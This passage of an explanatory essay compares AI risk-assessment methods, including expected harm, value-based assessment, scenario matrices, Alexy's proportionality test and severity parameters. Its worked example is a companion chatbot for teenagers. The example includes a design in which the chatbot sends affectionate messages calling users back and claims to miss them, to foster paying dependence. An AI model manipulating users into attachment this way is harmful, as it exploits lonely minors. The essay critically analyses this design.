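Missed crises rank first. If a colleague thinks the team has underrated reliance and raises its severity from 0.05 to 0.1, the expected harm from reliance doubles to 30,000 and it moves to the top of the list, although nothing about the chatbot has changed. Reliance ranks first at any severity above 20,000 / 300,000, or about 0.067, so the order can depend on whether someone chose 0.06 or 0.07, a choice few people could explain.

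The probability of reliance is just as uncertain, because reliance grows gradually and somebody has to decide when it counts as harm. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) lists signs from social media research that could help with that decision, such as restlessness, lost sleep, failed attempts to cut down and trouble with friends. A team that required several of these signs would count fewer users as harmed but rate the harm to each as more severe.

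More expertise may not settle the severity of a missed crisis either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) measured how much three experts agreed when rating answers to people with mental health problems. For the severity of potential harm, only about 19% of the variation in a single expert's ratings reflected real differences between the answers, and the rest was disagreement and measurement error. Averaging the three ratings raised the figure to about 41%. The experts disagreed most about the answers with the highest stakes, and their disagreement was systematic because they followed different clinical frameworks. If the team halved the severity of a missed crisis to 500, its expected harm would fall to 10,000, the same as for exposed chats.

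Some people think that no number of mild harms can add up to a grave one, and they would reject the calculation whatever severity it used. At a severity of 0.1, it treats 200,000 teenagers who rely too much on a chatbot as equal to 20 whose crisis goes unnoticed.

### Choosing a safeguard

If missed crises come first, the obvious response is to pay counsellors to review conversations that the software flags. If reliance comes first, the company might set a daily time limit and stop sending messages that call users back. But the largest harm isn't necessarily the one that a safeguard can reduce most, which was Cox's objection to using risk matrices to allocate money. Suppose the team estimates these effects:

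| Safeguard | Effect | Harm removed if reliance has severity 0.05 | Harm removed if it has severity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors review flagged chats | 30% fewer missed crises | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Daily limit and no messages calling users back | 40% fewer reliant users | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| The company deletes chats after 30 days | 80% fewer exposures | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Deleting chats removes the most harm at the original severity, even though exposure ranked last. The daily limit removes the most harm if the higher severity is used.

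The safeguards also affect each other. Counsellors have to read private chats, and some may gossip or lose a laptop. If this raises the probability of exposure from 0.01 to 0.013, it adds 3,000 to the expected harm and cancels half the benefit of the review. Deleting old chats also prevents counsellors from seeing that a user has been getting worse for months.

The team will have trouble checking its estimate for the counsellors. If they work as well as the team hopes, missed crises will fall from 20 in one year to 14 in the next. Even if the counsellors made no difference, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five. The company would learn more by having testers play teenagers in distress and counting how often the chatbot responds properly. These tests would measure the chatbot's behaviour, but not how many real users are in distress.

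### May the product seek attachment at all?

Suppose another team starts from four values: privacy, autonomy, human contact and the protection of children. A team following IEEE 7000 would identify its values by asking the people affected, but these four are enough to show how the assessment changes.

The most important new question is whether the company may try to make users attached to the chatbot at all. The safety team treated reliance as a side effect to reduce. But if the company writes the chatbot's messages so that users will miss it, because attached users keep paying, the product is designed to create reliance. A daily limit would make reliance less common, but a team concerned with autonomy might want the company to drop the messages altogether, along with any claim that the chatbot is lonely without the user, even if very few users were visibly harmed.

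That conclusion isn't obvious. Teenagers also become attached to singers and characters in novels, though a singer's fans can at least talk about the singer with each other. A shy teenager might use the chatbot to practise what he later says to a classmate. The stronger argument against seeking attachment is that the company controls the companion and profits when the user can't leave it.

The other values raise questions too. The safety team counted a loss of privacy only when outsiders saw the chats, which affected 10,000 users. But the company keeps the confessions of all one million users and may want to train its next model on them. Assessing human contact means also considering people who never use the product, such as a friend who now spends the lunch break alone. Sekwenz and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders and ask assessors to list them for every part of a system.

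Two of the values also conflict. Protecting children seems to require telling a parent when the chatbot detects a crisis. But a parent may be the cause, and teenagers who know about the alerts may stop confiding in the chatbot. The safety team's table doesn't include harm from the alerts, because the team would treat them as a safeguard.

Another new question is who was consulted, since the severity of 0.05 came from company staff. Parents might have put it much higher, and teenagers might have objected to the word "reliance". In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study, one professional recommended discussing risks to rights with people who have different perspectives. Another worried that assessing rights beyond privacy could mean "invading some other team's scope". At the chatbot company, the question of attachment could easily go unaddressed,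 because the privacy staff have no authority over the product's personality and the product staff's success depends on how often users return.

A value-based assessment cannot show how many crises the chatbot misses or whether its users see their friends less than they otherwise would. To test the effect on friendships, the company could give a random half of new users a version without the messages that prompt them to return, and six months later ask both groups about their friends. Comparing users with non-users would be less reliable because lonely teenagers are probably more likely to download a companion. The values also don't determine what the company should do if the messages make some users lonelier and others less lonely.

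### Risk scenarios from climate research

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that uses both severity-and-likelihood and value-based reasoning. Novelli and colleagues object that the AI Act assigns a risk level mainly by a system's field of use. Under the Act, a companion chatbot would probably count as limited risk whether its users are adults who want recipes or lonely 13-year-olds. They would let the level depend on the scenario.

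They borrow their risk factors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and from later climate research. A flood does more damage where more people live in its path, where they are poor, and where nobody has built a dyke. The same four factors apply to the chatbot:

| Factor | Meaning | In the chatbot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Sources of harm | Missed hints of distress, messages calling users back, stored chats |
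| Exposure | People and values within reach | Users and their friends; health, privacy and human contact |
| Vulnerability | What makes them easier to harm | Age, loneliness, illness, no adult to turn to |
| Response | Measures already in place | Links to a crisis line, age checks, data protection law |

Exposure has a wider meaning here than in Mantelero's method, where it is the number of people a harm could reach.

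The method's main addition is an analysis of how these factors interact. Some add up, as when a data leak and a missed crisis happen independently. Others compound. For example, loneliness and a stream of affectionate messages may together create a dependence that neither would create alone. Others cascade, as when a user who relies on the chatbot sees less of her friends, so nobody else is there to notice when she is in trouble.

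A cascade can change the choice of safeguard. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed crises happen among the 300,000 reliant users, a rate of 50 per million, compared with about 7 per million among the others. If reliance causes the whole difference, a daily limit that prevents 120,000 cases of reliance also prevents about five missed crises. The limit then removes about 11,000 points of harm instead of 6,000, more than deleting the chats does, even at the lower severity. The safety team treated the three harms as separate, so its table couldn't show this effect.

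The extra benefit exists only if reliance causes the difference. Teenagers who are already unwell may instead be more likely to rely on the chatbot. Under this method, the assessor looks for the connection but needs evidence about users to establish it.

### From the scenario to a risk category

Next, the assessor estimates a likelihood from the hazards and the existing responses, and a severity from the hazards, the exposure and the vulnerability. A risk matrix turns the two into one of the Act's four categories. It has five levels of severity, from negligible to major, and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. The chatbot's results depend heavily on which event the assessor chooses:

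| Event within a year | Likelihood | Severity | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses a given user's crisis | 0.00002 | Major | Limited risk |
| The chatbot misses at least one crisis | Almost 1 | Major | Unacceptable risk |
| A given user becomes reliant | 0.3 | Light | Minimal risk |
| A given user becomes reliant | 0.3 | Serious | High risk |

The bands are also far too wide for rare harms. The lowest runs from 0 to 20%, so the chatbot could miss a thousand times as many crises, 20,000 a year, and still be classed as limited risk for a single user. Bands that each cover a factor of ten, as most of Wisakanto and colleagues' do, would avoid this problem. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might assign some cells of their matrix to different categories.

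### The proportionality test

The category is provisional until the assessor has checked whether its legal restrictions are proportionate. Novelli and colleagues take this test from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. It has three requirements:

- **Suitability.** The restriction must promote the value it is meant to protect. An age limit that any teenager can get round by typing a false birthday would probably fail.
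- **Necessity.** No milder measure may work equally well. If dropping the affectionate messages protected users as well as a ban, the ban would fail.
- **Balance.** The more a restriction damages one value, the more important it must be to protect the other.

To check the balance, they use a simplified version of Alexy's formula:

Weight = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

I is how much the category's restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, which here might be company for lonely teenagers. It is 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk, 4 for high risk and 16 for a ban. C is how important it is in this scenario to uphold the competing value, here the protection of children. It is 1 (light), 2 (moderate), 4 (severe) or 16 (major). W₁ and W₂ are the importance of the two values in general. The restrictions are too lenient if the result is below 1 and too strict if it is above 4.

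Suppose the assessor considers the two values equally important in general, so W₁ and W₂ cancel out:

| Importance of protecting children here | Limited-risk duties | High-risk requirements | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (2) | 1 (passes) | 2 (passes) | 8 (too strict) |
| Severe (4) | 0.5 (too lenient) | 1 (passes) | 4 (passes) |
| Major (16) | 0.125 (too lenient) | 0.25 (too lenient) | 1 (passes) |

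The assessor's choice between "moderate" and "major" decides whether the chatbot should be banned or needs little more than a notice that it is a machine. In the middle case, both the high-risk requirements and the ban pass, so the assessor has to return to the necessity test and ask whether the requirements would protect users as well as a ban would.

Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can set compulsory numbers for rights in advance, and write that they use figures for clarity. Still, an assessor using the formula must state how much the people who benefit from the system would lose under the restrictions. The method also includes the risks that regulation itself creates. A ban on companions for teenagers might send some of them to general-purpose chatbots whose makers never considered lonely 13-year-olds. The expected-harm table had no place for this effect, and a team thinking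 only about the product's values could miss it too.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, treats the balancing as a qualitative judgement and every conclusion as provisional. A regulator could allow the chatbot on the assumption that it helps shy users make friends, then withdraw permission if a trial showed the opposite. This approach suits the chatbot better than a number between 1 and 4, because most of what matters about the chatbot is still unknown.

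### Grading an interference with a right

Malgieri and Santos start from rights and concentrate on severity. They criticize other methods for defining severity with synonyms such as "gravity" and "intensity". They instead propose more concrete parameters, grouped by how seriously the law treats the breach, how people perceive it, and what it changes in their lives.

The legal group includes any ranking of breaches in the law itself, such as higher fines for some, and any special duty of care towards the people affected. It also covers how long the breach lasts, how many people it involves, whether it is reversible, and whether it breaks several laws at once. Perception has three levels: society, the group affected and the individual. The effects on people's lives include lost money and time, the number of people affected, their health and relationships, and how hard it would be to restore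 their earlier situation.

The assessor rates each parameter as low, medium or high. These are possible ratings for two of the chatbot's interferences, where "high" always means more severe:

| Parameter | Leak of 10,000 users' chats | Design that seeks attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness in law | High: intimate data about children | Medium: users are children, but the rule is less clear |
| Duration | Low: the company closes the leak in a day | High: every day for months |
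| People involved | Medium: 10,000 | High: all one million |
| Parents' perception | High | High |
| Users' perception | High: shame and fear | Low: many enjoy it |
| Lost time | Low | High |
| Relationships | High: classmates read the chats | Medium: less time with friends |
| Reversibility | High: nobody can recall the copies | Medium: habits can change |

The safety team had rated a leak as 20 times as severe as reliance for each person affected. The table helps explain why someone might still consider the design as serious as the leak, since the design lasts much longer and reaches everyone. It also records the disagreement between parents and users, which a single number would not show.

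The users' opinion isn't decisive. Malgieri and Santos cite guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights about people who feel safe on a platform because it promises to anonymise their data, unaware that others can still identify them. Teenagers may likewise misjudge the chatbot's effect on them. Even lost time is hard to rate, because people's preferences change while they use a product. Malgieri and Santos mention someone who opens a social media site intending to stay five minutes and stays for an hour. Whether the extra 55 minutes count as lost depends on whether that person is asked before, during or after the visit.

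The same guidance warns against looking only at how many people each harm affects. If three harms each affect five people in a hundred, it matters whether the same five suffer all three. With the chatbot, the teenagers whose chats leak may also be the ones who rely on it most, because they have told it the most.

Malgieri and Santos want a person to judge the interference as a whole instead of adding up the ratings. This avoids false precision, but two assessors could agree on every row and still disagree about which interference is worse. Some parameters also overlap. Reversibility, for example, appears in both the legal group and the group on people's lives, and Malgieri and Santos concede that the boundary between the two groups isn't always clear.

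A more serious limitation is that the method looks for the breach of a legal rule. Data protection law provides such a rule for the leak. For attachment, the assessor would have to argue that the company exploits its users' age badly enough to fall under the AI Act's ban, or that it breaks the law on unfair commercial practices. If neither argument works, the assessment could leave out the question that mattered most to the values team. The parameters for perception help a little, since Malgieri and Santos say social attitudes can guide the assessor where legislation doesn't identify a violation.

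They leave likelihood aside, partly because they expect it to be easier to quantify once the assessor knows what to look for. That is true of the leak, since companies have experience with data breaches. It is doubtful for missed crises, because an assessor can understand what a missed crisis is without having any idea whether there are 20 or 200 a year.

### Evidence from practice

There is little evidence that either proposal works. Novelli and colleagues illustrate theirs with a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but did not test their method on a real system. One of their sample calculations uses a weight of 8, which isn't on their scale. They concede that such detailed assessments could discourage companies from using AI in the short term, and suggest that the EU list the main risk factors for each field to make the work easier.

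AI4People's *The AI Act Mitigation Initiative* adopts the method and offers to help deployers reassess their systems' risk levels, which could reduce the deployers' legal duties. This shows interest in the method but does not show that its results are correct.

Malgieri and Santos's article likewise contains no trial, but Sekwenz and colleagues, who include Malgieri, have since built the parameters into a free online tool. It is for very large platforms and search engines, which must assess their effects on fundamental rights under the EU's Digital Services Act. They discussed the tool's design in workshops with 4, 11 and 20 participants. In the smallest workshop, 45% of the comments were suggestions for improvement and about a quarter were approval of the tool as it was. Some of the four participants had co-written the paper on the tool, so the approval is weak evidence that the tool is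 good.

The makers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, use the tool while playing different institutions. The case concerned sexualised AI images of people who had not consented. The simulated campaign group rated the interference with non-discrimination 5 out of 5, the simulated European Commission 3, and the platform's simulated compliance team 2. The compliance team gave lower ratings for every right except freedom of expression. Sekwenz and colleagues stress that these results are not empirical evidence. A language model told to play a compliance team may only reproduce what people say about compliance teams.

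There is also little evidence of use by organisations. Five of the professionals in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* described experience with fundamental rights assessments. Two had used the Dutch IAMA questionnaire, and the other three named no method.

The simulation revealed one problem that the makers can fix. For financial loss, the simulated compliance team gave a 4, while the simulated regulator and auditor gave a 2. The compliance team had apparently rated the platform's own losses instead of the users'. A real company could make the same mistake with the chatbot by counting the subscriptions it would lose if it dropped the affectionate messages. The form should therefore ask how much money the users would lose.
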